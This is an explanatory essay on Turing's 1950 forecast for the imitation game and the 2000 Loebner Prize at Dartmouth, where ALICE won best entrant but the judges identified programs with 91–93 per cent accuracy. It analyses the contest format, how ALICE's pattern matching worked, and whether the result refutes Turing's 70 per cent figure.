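# The 2000 Loebner Prize at Dartmouth and Turing's forecast for the year 2000

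## Turing's forecast and the prize that was used to check it

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing forecast that in about fifty years a computer would hold a typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70 per cent chance of telling it apart from a human after five minutes. In early 2000 Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, hosted the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that ranked conversation programs by how human they seemed to judges, partly to compare Turing's figure with a real result. Richard Wallace's program ALICE won the prize for best entrant. The judges were reportedly right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen, far above Turing's maximum of 70 per cent. How much this counts against Turing depends on exactly what he forecast and what kind of contest the Loebner Prize was.

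### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question whether machines can think, judged it "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and replaced it with a parlour game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out from their typed answers which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator choose correctly. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, but that insisting she is the real woman would not help, since the man can type the same thing.

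A machine then takes the man's part. Turing replaced his original question with whether the interrogator would now go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man. Most readers have since settled on a simpler version, in which an interrogator must tell a hidden human from a hidden machine, and this is what "imitation game" and "Turing test" usually mean.

Players in the test type their answers so that the interrogator can't judge them by their looks or voices. The interrogator can ask about almost any subject, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The machine is also allowed to deceive the interrogator. In Turing's example, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and then gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred.

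### The 70 per cent forecast

Turing made the forecast in a single sentence, just before his replies to nine objections, so that readers would know where he stood. He believed that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program computers, "with a storage capacity of about 10⁹", to play the game so well that "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70 per cent chance of telling the two players apart after "five minutes of questioning". All of these details matter when checking the forecast.

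Turing's date was approximate, but only slightly. Later in the paper he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described", so anyone who ran the game in 2000 could fairly claim to be following his instructions.

Turing's storage figure of 10⁹ is in binary digits, or bits, because he defined storage capacity as the logarithm, to base two, of the number of states a machine can be in. It equals 125 megabytes, about six thousand times the capacity of the computer then running at Manchester, which held about 165,000 bits. The BBC's *Alan Turing* notes that its writer's iPhone had more than 500 times the storage Turing thought necessary.

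Turing based his storage figure of about 10⁹ bits on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favored the low end and thought the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of the total. He was not much worried about hardware and doubted that machines needed to get faster. He thought the hard part was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at that pace for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. (Sixty people each writing a thousand digits every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, which is consistent with his storage figure and date.) He hoped for a faster method, and suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it.

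Turing's 1950 paper does not describe the "average interrogator". In a radio broadcast two years later, he said that the questioners "should not be expert about machines", which would rule out a panel of computer scientists. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) sets this remark beside the original wording. Turing also did not specify how the five minutes should be divided between the two hidden players.

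The percentage in Turing's forecast is easy to misread. In a paired format, the interrogator must decide which of two participants is the human and which is the machine, so every wrong answer means that the machine was chosen as the human. Saying that interrogators will be right at most 70 per cent of the time is therefore the same as saying that the machine will be chosen as the human at least 30 per cent of the time.

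An interrogator who guesses at random will be right half the time, so even a flawless imitation would reduce average accuracy only to 50 per cent. Turing's figure of 70 per cent is between that and the 100 per cent of an interrogator who always identifies the machine. In a simple model, the interrogator identifies the machine with certainty in a share *d* of games and guesses in the rest. Accuracy is then *d* + (1 − *d*)/2, which equals 0.7 when *d* is 0.4. On this model, Turing was forecasting a machine that interrogators would identify with certainty in no more than two games out of five.

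None of this arithmetic applies to a one-at-a-time format, where the judge assesses each hidden party separately. The judge can mistake a program for a human or a human for a program, and the two errors are unrelated. For example, a judge who calls every party a machine is never fooled by a program but misidentifies every human.

Turing's forecast is also about a probability, which a handful of conversations cannot establish. He did not specify how many games should be played. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that decent evidence for the 70 per cent figure would require a reasonably large number of games.

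### The companion forecast, the missing pass mark and the 1952 remark

Turing made another forecast shortly afterwards. He believed that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". No contest can test this forecast because it is about how people talk, and either it or the 70 per cent forecast could come true while the other failed.

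Gonçalves thinks the two belong together. He reads the 30 per cent misidentification rate as a rough numerical expression of what it is like to live in a culture where thinking machines are commonplace, and the imitation game as a thought experiment that Turing never meant anyone to run and score. This reading has some support, since Turing changed the players from page to page, left out most of what an experimenter would need, and admitted just before his line about the end of the century that he had been offering "recitations tending to produce belief". But in that line he does tell the reader to wait and then do the experiment, and earlier in the paper he remarked that one could use a number of interrogators and compile statistics on how often they were right. His forecast gives a percentage, a time limit and a date, so it can turn out false, whatever else he meant by it.

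Turing's forecast describes how far he expected programmers to have got by a certain date. It does not set a pass mark, although people often treat 30 per cent as the score at which a machine passes the Turing test, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records a continuing dispute over whether the forecast sets the terms for scoring at all. The standard Turing proposed was comparative: whether the interrogator goes wrong as often with the machine as with the man who imitates a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, argues that the man-woman game is therefore part of the scoring and not just a warm-up. If men fooled interrogators in 45 per cent of games, a machine that managed 30 per cent would fall short. A program could thus fulfil the forecast without passing the test, and a failed forecast would not affect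 the merits of the test.

Turing's later comments support keeping the two separate, though imperfectly. In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, published as Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* In the game Turing described there, a jury replaced the lone interrogator, and each juror questioned a single hidden party, which was sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. To pass, the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Turing included real men because he worried that jurors afraid of looking foolish would otherwise answer "machine" every time without thinking.

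Turing gave his much longer estimate for this jury game. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied the scripts, recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that he thought it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". She concludes that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000.

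She is right that he never gave that date for passing in the 1950 paper. The two estimates are still hard to reconcile, because the 1950 game also allowed almost any question, and a machine that wins 30 per cent of its games surely stands some chance in the jury game. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing again named the end of the century, this time for answers that nobody could tell from a human being's, according to The Aperiodical's (2018) summary of the script. Perhaps he had grown more cautious by 1952, or had a longer and harsher interrogation in mind. Either way, the century-long estimate was for success in the jury game, and the fifty-year one was for limiting interrogators to 70 per cent correct identifications after five minutes.

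### The Loebner Prize before 2000

For four decades nobody set up a regular public contest based on Turing's proposal. Hugh Loebner, whose company made portable dance floors and folding table legs, had the idea for one in 1988. According to *Loebner competition to test computers*, an article in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, he believed he could write a program that would pass the Turing test, then found there was no competition to enter it in. He worked with the psychologist Robert Epstein, of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, and the first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991.

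The fullest account of that day, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), is hostile. Shieber was a Harvard computer scientist who had served as one of the referees. The prize committee, led by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, knew that no program of the time had any chance in Turing's open-ended game, so it restricted the game. Each hidden participant had one declared topic, and judges had to keep to it and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Education Week (1993) describes referees moving about the room to monitor the conversations.

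The ten judges answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special expertise in computing, so they fit Turing's "average interrogator" reasonably well. The plan was for six programs and four confederates (hidden humans who converse with the judges alongside the programs), but the rented computers failed and only two confederates could take part. Press deadlines then cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

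Turing's game ends in a single decision, right or wrong, which cannot rank six programs. Each judge therefore ranked all the hidden parties from least to most human, and the program with the best average rank won. Each judge also drew a line across the ranking to separate the supposed machines from the supposed humans. The line did not affect the prize, but it was the only part of the procedure that measured the judges' accuracy.

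Both human confederates had better average rankings than every program. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", won the $1,500 prize, and five of the ten judges took it for a human. Across all six programs, the judges mistook a program for a human in eight of sixty judgments, or about 13 per cent. Three judges also mistook a confederate who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer.

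Five judges out of ten is well over 30 per cent, nine years before Turing's date, but his forecast required more than that percentage. Shieber explained why the result was unimpressive. Whimsical conversation is a style more than a topic, so a program that answers with a non sequitur is still being whimsical. The obvious way to expose it was to type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules forbade. The judges also knew that at least two of the parties were human, and with exactly two present, any judge who mistook a confederate for a program had to mistake a program for a human. Epstein replied that this could have forced the error in only two cases. Even so, the program got its 50 per cent under rules that excluded the hard questions.

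Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same program on a new topic, and then twice more. From 1995 the organisers let judges talk about anything, which brought the contest much closer to Turing's game. The 1999 contest took place at Flinders University in South Australia, where Robby Garner's program Albert One won for the second year running.

By then the yearly award was a bronze medal and $2,000 for the program the judges found most human. The larger prizes required a program to meet a fixed standard. *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* (de Aenlle, 2001) lists them as they stood the year after Dartmouth: a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that fooled half the judges in a text conversation, and a gold medal and $100,000 for one that could also sound and look like a person. Nobody ever won either prize. Fooling half the judges is harder than meeting Turing's threshold. In a paired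 format, it is the result expected if judges cannot tell the program from the person at all.

Loebner required only that the committee hold a contest every year and award a prize at each one, so a program could win the bronze medal without fooling anyone. Even if the judges identified every program correctly, the one with the best average rank would still win. Shieber compared this to a yearly prize for human-powered flight set up in Leonardo da Vinci's day, which would go to a man with big springs on his shoes, and then to another man with bigger springs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was widely conceded that entrants built their programs to be the best of the year, with no thought of passing Turing's test. The 70 per cent forecast can therefore be checked only against the judges' yes-or-no decisions, not against which program won.

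James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth, was interested in those decisions. He had been writing about the Turing test since 1976, when he argued that it should be understood as a way of gathering evidence from which to infer intelligence, not as a definition of it. On this view, even a contest with a poor reputation could produce useful data. Moor coordinated a conference at the college, "Turing 2000: The Future of the Turing Test", which included the Loebner Prize. Some months beforehand, he told The Dartmouth that his real interest in the prize came from the prediction made for that year: "It would be interesting to see how the prediction compares with the reality."

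## The contest at Dartmouth: format, judges and winner

Moor's comparison took place on Friday 28 January 2000, the first day of a two-day conference. Akman and Blackburn (2000) give the dates in *Alan Turing and Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial for a journal issue marking fifty years since Turing's paper. They give the conference a slightly different title, "The Future of the Turing Test: The Next Fifty Years". Dartmouth's philosophy and computer science departments sponsored the conference with the college's program in linguistics and cognitive science.

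In October, The Dartmouth had reported that there would be a three-day conference and a contest pitting four or five programs against about as many humans. It also reversed Turing's forecast, reporting that he gave the interrogator only a 30 per cent chance of being right, which is worse than random guessing.

### The format

The fullest account of the contest is The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest*, which appeared within days and quotes Turing's forecast correctly. Six programs took part alongside four human confederates. The article names four of the programs: ALICE, e-Brain, ChatRascal and Algernon. Each conversation lasted about fifteen minutes. Afterwards the judges ranked all ten participants from most to least human and rated them on "responsiveness" and "human quality".

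To produce an accuracy figure, the judges must also have identified each party as a human or a machine, once after five minutes and again after fifteen. Neither account describes this step. The judges cannot simply have drawn a line across their finished rankings, as in 1991, because a judge five minutes into the first conversation had nobody else to rank. They probably wrote down one verdict on each party partway through the conversation and another at the end.

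If so, the format was one-at-a-time, whereas the October preview had described something closer to Turing's paired game. Either the organisers changed the plan or the reporter simplified it.

### The results

The judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen. Akman and Blackburn quote the same figures from the college's web page for the conference. The newspaper probably got them from the organisers too, so the two accounts should count as one report.

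The web page's next sentence, which the newspaper left out, is "No computer was mistaken for a human." So none of the six programs, including the winner, fooled a judge. The judges' only errors were mistaking people for computers, and The Dartmouth reported that at least one judge took three of the four confederates for computers.

The judges were a good deal worse at recognising people than the headline figures suggest. If each judge gave a verdict on all ten parties, 40 per cent of the verdicts were about humans, and all the errors fell within that 40 per cent. The judges then got humans wrong in 0.09/0.4, or 22.5 per cent, of cases after five minutes, and in 17.5 per cent after fifteen. (The web page's sentence may refer only to the final verdicts, in which case some of the early errors could have been about programs.)

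The two accounts omit much of what a reader would need to check these figures. Neither records how many judges there were, their names, or whether they were the non-experts Turing wanted. Both also leave out the ratings, the score sheets, the transcripts, and the order of the entrants below first place.

If, as before, each judge gave ten verdicts at each stage, the percentages imply a panel of at least seven. Six judges would have given sixty verdicts, and five errors out of sixty make an accuracy of 92 per cent while six make 90, so 91 is impossible. No smaller panel can produce 91 per cent either. Seven judges fit the figures with six errors after five minutes and five after fifteen, and ten judges fit exactly with nine errors and then seven. In either case, the improvement from 91 to 93 per cent amounts to one or two verdicts, so the extra ten minutes made very little difference.

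### The winner

ALICE won the award for best entrant, according to the student newspaper, the editorial and ALICE's programmer, Wallace, in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*. Wallace concludes there that ALICE does pass the Turing test, at least "for some of the people some of the time". At Dartmouth, however, the judges all recognised the six programs as programs, and ALICE won because they found it the most human of the six.

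Wallace came to conversation programs from robotics. According to the New York Times' *Approximating Life* (2002), in the early 1990s he put a camera online that visitors could steer by typing commands, and he noticed that they insulted it when it broke down. He wondered what would happen if it could answer back. He put the first version of ALICE online on 23 November 1995. The computer it ran on was already called Alice, and Wallace later made the name stand for Artificial Linguistic Internet Computer Entity.

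Wallace modeled ALICE on ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a therapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and Wallace says it had about 200 stored replies. The New York Times reported that Wallace quadrupled ALICE's total by adding 30,000 replies in the year after Dartmouth, which implies that ALICE had about 10,000 at the contest. More than 300 volunteers had contributed to Program B, the version that competed.

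### How ALICE worked

ALICE was a very long list of prepared replies with a fast way of choosing among them. Wallace called each item a category. A category has a pattern, the words someone might type, and a template, the reply. A pattern can include a wildcard, written as an asterisk, that stands for one or more words.

In one of Wallace's own examples, someone types "My mother takes care of me." The program stores its patterns in a tree, where all patterns beginning with "my" share a branch and those beginning with "my mother" share a smaller branch off it. It follows the typed words along the tree one at a time, trying the exact word at each fork before the asterisk. If no pattern continues with "my mother takes", the program falls back on the pattern MY MOTHER *, and the asterisk captures the remaining words, "takes care of me". The template for this pattern is "Who else in your family",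 followed by the captured words with "me" changed to "you", so the program prints "Who else in your family takes care of you?"

This looks like the reply of someone who was listening, but if the person had typed "My mother died in March", the same category would have produced "Who else in your family died in March?" To prevent this, somebody would have had to write a more specific category beforehand.

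Some templates simplify the input and send it back to be processed again, instead of supplying a reply. For example, "Do you know who Socrates is?" becomes "Who is Socrates?", so the author has to write the answer only once, however many ways people ask the question.

ALICE had almost no memory. In the system Wallace describes, a pattern can also depend on the program's own last sentence. If the program has just printed "Do you like movies?", a bare "yes" brings up "What is your favorite movie?" The program can also store a few labelled items, such as the user's name or the person "he" refers to. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* therefore goes slightly too far in describing ALICE's conversations as "stateless", meaning that nothing carries over from one exchange to the next. But the program keeps no general record of the conversation, so a judge could expose it by asking about something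 from five minutes earlier. Wallace did not see this as much of a handicap, because he thought most casual conversation between people works the same way.

When no other pattern fits, the program uses a catch-all pattern, a lone asterisk, and picks a line at random from a list. The lines are mostly questions, such as "How old are you?", meant to steer the person back to subjects for which the program has replies. Wallace once tried about forty such lines as conversation openers. "What is your favorite movie?" kept people talking longest, and "What do you think caused World War I?" did worst.

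Wallace expanded ALICE's list of replies by reading the logs of conversations on his website. He looked for inputs that had matched only a vague pattern or received a wrong reply, and wrote new categories for them, starting with the most common. This method, which he called targeting, works because people type much the same things to a chatbot, so a reply written for one visitor would serve many later ones. Wallace found that about 2,000 words covered 95 per cent of the first words typed to ALICE, and that on average fewer than two different words came next. The New York Times reported that the average conversation grew from three or four exchanges to twenty.

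The same article claims that people who met ALICE without knowing it was a program always assumed it was human. It gives no count, and "always" is hard to believe. Still, unsuspecting visitors are much easier to fool than judges. Wallace acknowledged that people question a program more aggressively when they know they are supposed to expose it. His logs came from the public, about half of them under 18, so ALICE was prepared for the questions the public asked.

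### Why the letter M question worked

The judges' questions ranged from "How are you?" to "What is a lie?" The Dartmouth, the college's student newspaper, singled out "What does the letter 'M' look like upside down?" as particularly effective at distinguishing the programs from the people.

Most people have never been asked what letter an M looks like upside down, but they can answer in a second or two by picturing an M and turning it over. ALICE couldn't picture the letter. It had only a character in a string of text, so it could print "W" only if someone had stored that answer in advance.

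Stored answers work well for ordinary facts. A file of ALICE's general knowledge, Wallace (2001), pairs the pattern HOW MANY CENTIMETERS * INCH with the reply "One inch = 2.54 cm approximately." This works because people do ask the question and the answer never changes. But the program does no arithmetic, so if a judge asked how many centimeters are in half an inch, the asterisk would match "half" along with the words around it, and the program would print the same reply.

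The letter question is harder for such a program. A wildcard in the pattern could capture whichever letter the judge named, but the template could only repeat that letter or print fixed text. Wallace could have written 26 separate answers, one for each letter, and after Dartmouth he had a reason to. But a judge could then ask how a J looks in a mirror, or which digit becomes a 9 when turned upside down. Each of these is easy to add to the list once somebody has asked it, but the judge chooses the question after the list is finished.

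ALICE did better with questions that were already famous. When Turing's interrogator asks for a sonnet, the player replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Wallace copied this reply into ALICE word for word as the response to any request beginning "write me a sonnet."

Moor told The Dartmouth that the year's entrants had not improved dramatically on earlier programs, that they "often miss the point of the question", and that they answered coherently only in restricted, formal contexts. He did not blame the test itself. In remarks that Salon later quoted, he granted that the test was of little use to many AI researchers, whose projects had nothing to do with human conversation, but he still considered it a long-range challenge for the field. If a computer could routinely converse as well as IBM's Deep Blue played chess, and nobody had reason to suspect trickery, he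 did not see how anyone could deny it some intelligence.

He expected it would be "a long, long time" before any program fooled someone after a five-minute conversation. Weintraub's program had already done this in the literal sense in 1991, but that year's rules would have forbidden the letter M question.

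## Whether the judges' accuracy refutes the forecast

In 2001 Moor published a paper comparing the prediction with what had happened. He concluded that the forecast was "disconfirmed", both by the result at Dartmouth and because AI research had no serious competitor in sight. He was defending Turing's test at the time, and thought it was premature to call the test dead.

Moor counted one of Turing's predictions, the 70 per cent forecast, as disconfirmed, one as confirmed and one as still outstanding. The confirmed one is presumably the forecast about how people would speak of machines. Hauser (2001) drew the same contrast in the same journal, in *Look who's moving the goal posts now*, calling the failure of the 70 per cent forecast "abject" and the forecast about language a success. The outstanding one is probably Turing's 1952 estimate of at least 100 years for the jury game, which still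 had about half a century left.

Robert Epstein, who had organised the first Loebner Prize, gave a more favourable assessment in his introduction to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008). He wrote that Turing "did reasonably well with his timeline", because by the 1990s some programs could occasionally pass as human for fifteen minutes or so, at least on specialised topics. Turing's forecast, however, gave a percentage for an average interrogator who could ask about almost anything, so occasional successes on specialised topics don't meet it. Epstein's assessment may still be fair to Turing's general sense of direction.

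### Comparing 91 per cent with 70 per cent

The Dartmouth judges probably assessed the parties one at a time. If so, their 91 per cent accuracy is not the quantity Turing forecast, which was accuracy in a game that pairs a human with a machine. Six of the ten parties at Dartmouth were programs, so a judge who marked all ten as machines without asking anything would have been right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing in Turing's game. This baseline also depends on the mix of parties. ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test* reports that a later contest, at Guildford in England, had ten programs and two humans, so the same strategy would have scored 83 per cent there.

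A defender of Turing could go further and argue that the Dartmouth judges were testing the wrong prediction. Epstein and colleagues describe the 1952 jury game, for which Turing allowed a century, as quite similar in structure to the Loebner Prize. Later organisers treated one-to-one and paired conversations as separate tests. According to *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, the 2008 contest used one-to-one conversations in its preliminary phase and paired ones in its final.

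It is possible, though, to estimate how the same judges would have done in a paired game. Suppose they accept real humans as human in a share *h* of cases and accept a given program as human in a share *f*, and that the two verdicts are independent. Now give a judge one of each. A judge who accepts the human and rejects the program chooses correctly, and one who does the reverse chooses wrongly. A judge who accepts both or rejects both has to guess, and is right half the time. Adding these cases together gives

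accuracy = (1 + *h* − *f*)/2.

This equals 0.7 when *h* − *f* is 0.4. On this model, the forecast comes true if judges accept humans at most 40 percentage points more often than they accept the program.

If the Dartmouth figures cover all ten parties and the judges never mistook a program for a human, the judges accepted humans 77.5 per cent of the time after five minutes. The formula then gives (1 + 0.775 − 0)/2, or about 89 per cent. The real figure would probably have been higher, because a judge who suspects both parties of being programs will usually still find one more human than the other. The objection about format is therefore correct, but it does little to support Turing's forecast.

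### How an average can hide the best program

The estimate of 89 per cent depends on a fooling rate of zero, and the evidence for that rate is one sentence on the college web page stating that no computer was mistaken for a human. That sentence could be a loose summary, meaning only that no program convinced the panel as a whole. Taken alone, the figures in The Dartmouth would allow a much better result for one of the programs.

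Those figures don't show whether the judges' accuracy covers all ten parties or only the six programs. Ten judges' verdicts on all ten parties would total 100, with 91 and then 93 correct. Nine judges' verdicts on the programs alone would total 54, and 49 and then 50 correct would be 90.7 and 92.6 per cent, which round to the same published figures. Both panel sizes are assumptions, although the 1991 contest had ten judges and the one at Guildford had nine. If the web page's sentence is literally true, the figures must include the humans, because judges who never mistook a program for a human would have scored 100 per cent on programs alone.

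Suppose there were ten judges and the figures cover everyone. The judges then made seven errors after fifteen minutes. Three confederates were each taken for a computer by at least one judge, so if those mistakes were among the final verdicts, at most four of the errors concerned programs. Four errors in sixty verdicts is an average fooling rate of under 7 per cent. But if all four errors concerned the same program, that program fooled 40 per cent of the panel.

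The 1991 contest had a similar result. Shieber reports eight errors about programs and three about the Shakespeare expert, so the judges were right in 69 of 80 verdicts, or 86 per cent, but Weintraub's program fooled half the panel. The judges accepted the two confederates in 17 of 20 verdicts, so the formula gives a paired accuracy of 67.5 per cent for his program and 86 per cent for the average program that year. Weintraub's result is just inside Turing's limit, though under rules that Turing never proposed. Turing's forecast requires only one good program, so the best program's score is the relevant one.

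At Dartmouth, however, even a 40 per cent fooling rate would not have brought the judges' accuracy down to 70 per cent. If four of the seven final errors were about one program and the other three were about humans, the judges accepted humans in 37 of 40 verdicts, and the formula gives an accuracy of 76 per cent. After five minutes, the time Turing specified, the same judges had made nine errors. Their accuracy would have been as low as 70 per cent only if at least five of those nine errors were about the same program.

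Even without the web page, there are good reasons to doubt that a program fooled five of the ten judges. Within days of the contest, Moor predicted that no program would fool anyone for a long time, which would be strange if one had just fooled half his judges. Fooling five judges would also have met the requirement for Loebner's silver medal, which would have been big news.

Wallace, ALICE's programmer, had every reason to mention a near miss, but in *History of Alice* he claims only that the panels of 2000 and 2001 ranked it the "most human computer", and he concedes that no computer had ever ranked above the humans. He must mean the panel's overall ranking, because BBC News' *Chatty computer wins again* (2001) reports that one judge in 2001 found ALICE more lifelike than one of the confederates. The BBC considered a single judge's ranking newsworthy, but no similar report survives from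 Dartmouth.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* says programs came closest to Turing's 30 per cent in 2008, when the best entrant fooled three of twelve judges. This claim overlooks Weintraub's result under the restricted rules, but it implies that no program fooled four or more of ten judges in 2000. The judges' score sheets would settle the matter if they recorded each judge's verdict on each party after five minutes.

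### The programs nobody entered

Turing forecast what it would be "possible" to program, but a contest tests only the programs people enter. By 2000 most leading laboratories had been avoiding the Loebner Prize for years. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) describes the regular entrants as eccentric, self-taught hackers and robot builders. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the prize "obnoxious and stupid" and offered money to anyone who could persuade Loebner to abolish it. A poor result from the entrants might therefore reveal little about what the best programmers could have done, so Moor also needed his point about the lack of serious competitors.

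Shieber argued that a prize encourages research only if its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond current technology. His example was the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which a British industrialist set up in 1959 and a team won in 1977. Unrestricted conversation was much further beyond current technology. Researchers had learned how hard language was, and they were making measurable progress on narrower tasks, such as answering questions from a database or transcribing speech. He wrote that the time they spent trying to win the Loebner Prize would not further the field. The number of programs entered fell from six to three in the contest's second year.

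Dennett, who had chaired the prize committee, put more of the blame on the rules. According to Salon, he thought passing the test took "too much Disney and not enough science" to be a sensible project for a serious laboratory. He proposed a qualifying round, modeled on the compulsory figures that skaters once had to trace before free skating. Computer programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, or cope with arguments that left a premise unstated, and only those that did well would advance to the conversation round. Loebner rejected the plan, and Dennett resigned.

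Dennett compared the contest to a race to the bottom of a mountain that a car can win by driving off the cliff and landing upside down on the finish line. Nobody would enter a Ferrari in such a race. The 1991 contest partly supports this comparison. One entrant was Kenneth Colby, known for PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. In an earlier experiment, psychiatrists reading transcripts had done no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients. Colby's program fooled two of the ten Loebner judges, far fewer than Weintraub's whimsical program did.

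Salon's writer didn't accept this defence of the laboratories. He thought they had given up on imitating conversation because they had promised it decades earlier and then found they couldn't do it, and he pointed out that a laboratory that entered and lost would suffer only embarrassment. Wallace similarly claimed that no other school of AI had produced a machine that came close to ALICE in the imitation game. Neither man was neutral, but Shieber and Dennett didn't point to any program, in a laboratory or elsewhere, that could have done what Turing forecast.

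The laboratories' reasons for staying away support Moor. Shieber thought they were right to ignore the prize because nobody was close to the goal. Dennett's Ferrari was a system that really understood language but could still lose to a hobby program in front of the judges. Such a system might have been better science than ALICE, but if it couldn't beat ALICE at seeming human, it couldn't have made the forecast come true.

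Reading "possible" as "possible with enough effort" would make Turing's forecast impossible to refute. He had imagined sixty people programming for fifty years, and no laboratory tried anything like that. Perhaps such a team would have succeeded by 2000, but the same excuse could be made for any forecast of what people will be able to build. This reading also conflicts with Turing's advice to do the experiment at the end of the century, which makes sense only if he expected somebody to have written a program worth testing.

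### Few judges and an approximate date

A hundred verdicts from only ten judges would be weaker evidence than a hundred independent verdicts. One very suspicious judge could account for four of the errors about humans, and one confederate with an odd manner could mislead the whole panel. With different judges or confederates, the 77.5 per cent could easily have been 65 or 90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses several famous successes, including Weintraub's, because the trials were too small to show how an average interrogator would do, and the same objection applies to failures.

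Still, a small sample can make a large effect look very unlikely. ALICE got one verdict from each judge, so those verdicts are independent, or nearly so. If the judges accepted humans 77.5 per cent of the time, ALICE needed a fooling rate of 37.5 per cent to bring a paired game down to 70 per cent accuracy. The chance that a program with that fooling rate would fool none of ten judges is 0.625¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. With seven judges, the smallest panel that fits the published figures, it is still under 4 per cent. (Judges who recognised humans more reliably would make ALICE's task harder. If they never mistook a human for a machine, it would need to fool 60 per cent of them.)

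These odds apply only to judges like those at Dartmouth, and nobody recorded who they were. This is the weakest point in the case against Turing, because expertise makes judges a good deal more accurate. Shieber noted that computer experts could readily pick out the 1991 programs, which had fooled members of the public eight times. If Moor's panel came from the conference audience, average interrogators might have done noticeably worse.

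Judges with no knowledge of computers probably wouldn't have done badly enough to bear out Turing's forecast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contest transcripts from the preceding decade show judges easily exposing the programs with "not-very-subtle lines of questioning". It takes no knowledge of computers to ask what an M looks like upside down and notice that the reply makes no sense.

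Turing's paper appeared in October 1950, so the Dartmouth contest took place about nine months before the fifty years were up, and "about fifty years" must allow at least a few years on either side. But the Loebner Prize entrants didn't reach 30 per cent in those years either, and their best result under open rules, the three judges out of twelve, came 58 years after the forecast. HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* is more generous. It says the forecast came true at a contest in 2014 and that Turing was "just a few years out". Fourteen years late on a fifty-year forecast might still be a good guess at the pace of progress for someone writing in 1950, but if the forecast only came true in 2014, no such program existed in 2000.

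## How the result is cited and what later tests found

The 91 per cent figure is the contest result most directly comparable with Turing's forecast, but hardly anyone quotes it. It is hard to find in print outside The Dartmouth and the editorial by Akman and Blackburn, both from 2000.

In *The status and future of the Turing test*, Moor (2001) used the contest as he had planned, as evidence that the 70 per cent forecast had failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches much the same conclusion, but its discussion of the forecast considers Loebner entrants as a group rather than Dartmouth alone. It says that by the end of the century they had come "nowhere near the standard that Turing envisaged". That judgment draws on a decade of transcripts, so it would hold even if Dartmouth's percentages were wrong.

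Popular accounts tend to mention only that ALICE won, as the New York Times profile of Wallace does. In *N.Y. Times Magazine Chats With ALICE Bot Creator* on the technology site Slashdot, aridg recommended the profile and described ALICE as the program that "won first place in several competitions for realistic human-like conversation". This description is accurate but omits that all the judges at Dartmouth recognised ALICE as a program.

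ALICE won again in 2001 and 2004. In 2001 it faced only two confederates instead of the usual four, and BBC News reported that it won by a greater margin than in 2000. At the 2004 contest in New York, it beat three other finalists. *A.L.I.C.E*, an academic paper about the program, lists the three wins and ranks ALICE "head and shoulders above" its rivals. A reader commenting on *Um, Who is saying me won the LOEBNER PRIZE?* (2004), a blog post about the third win, thought it trivial to expose such a program. ALICE could easily have been both better than its rivals and trivial to expose, since the prize compared programs with one another.

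Rollo Carpenter, whose program Jabberwacky came second in 2004, told BBC News that "a hand-coded system cannot keep up" with one that learns. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, later overtook hand-coded systems.

### How the forecast became a pass mark

Later accounts often change Turing's forecast. The Dartmouth's 1999 preview gave his 70 per cent figure as 30. Chernicky's notice for the same contest, *Alan Turing's Prediction for the Year 2000*, said that Turing had forecast answers "indistinguishable from those of human beings", which would mean 50 per cent accuracy in a paired game. The International Herald Tribune (2001) wrote that Turing "thought the test would have been passed by 2000". Shieber gives the 70 per cent correctly but presents it as a forecast that computers would pass the test "at a reasonably sophisticated level".

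The 30 per cent figure has also been treated as the score a program needs to pass. *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* (Strickland, 2008), a report on that year's Loebner Prize, describes programs competing to be the first to pass, with the "goal of duping 30 percent of the judges". The figure is arithmetically correct for a paired game, but Turing was estimating how average interrogators would do, not setting a target for one panel on one weekend.

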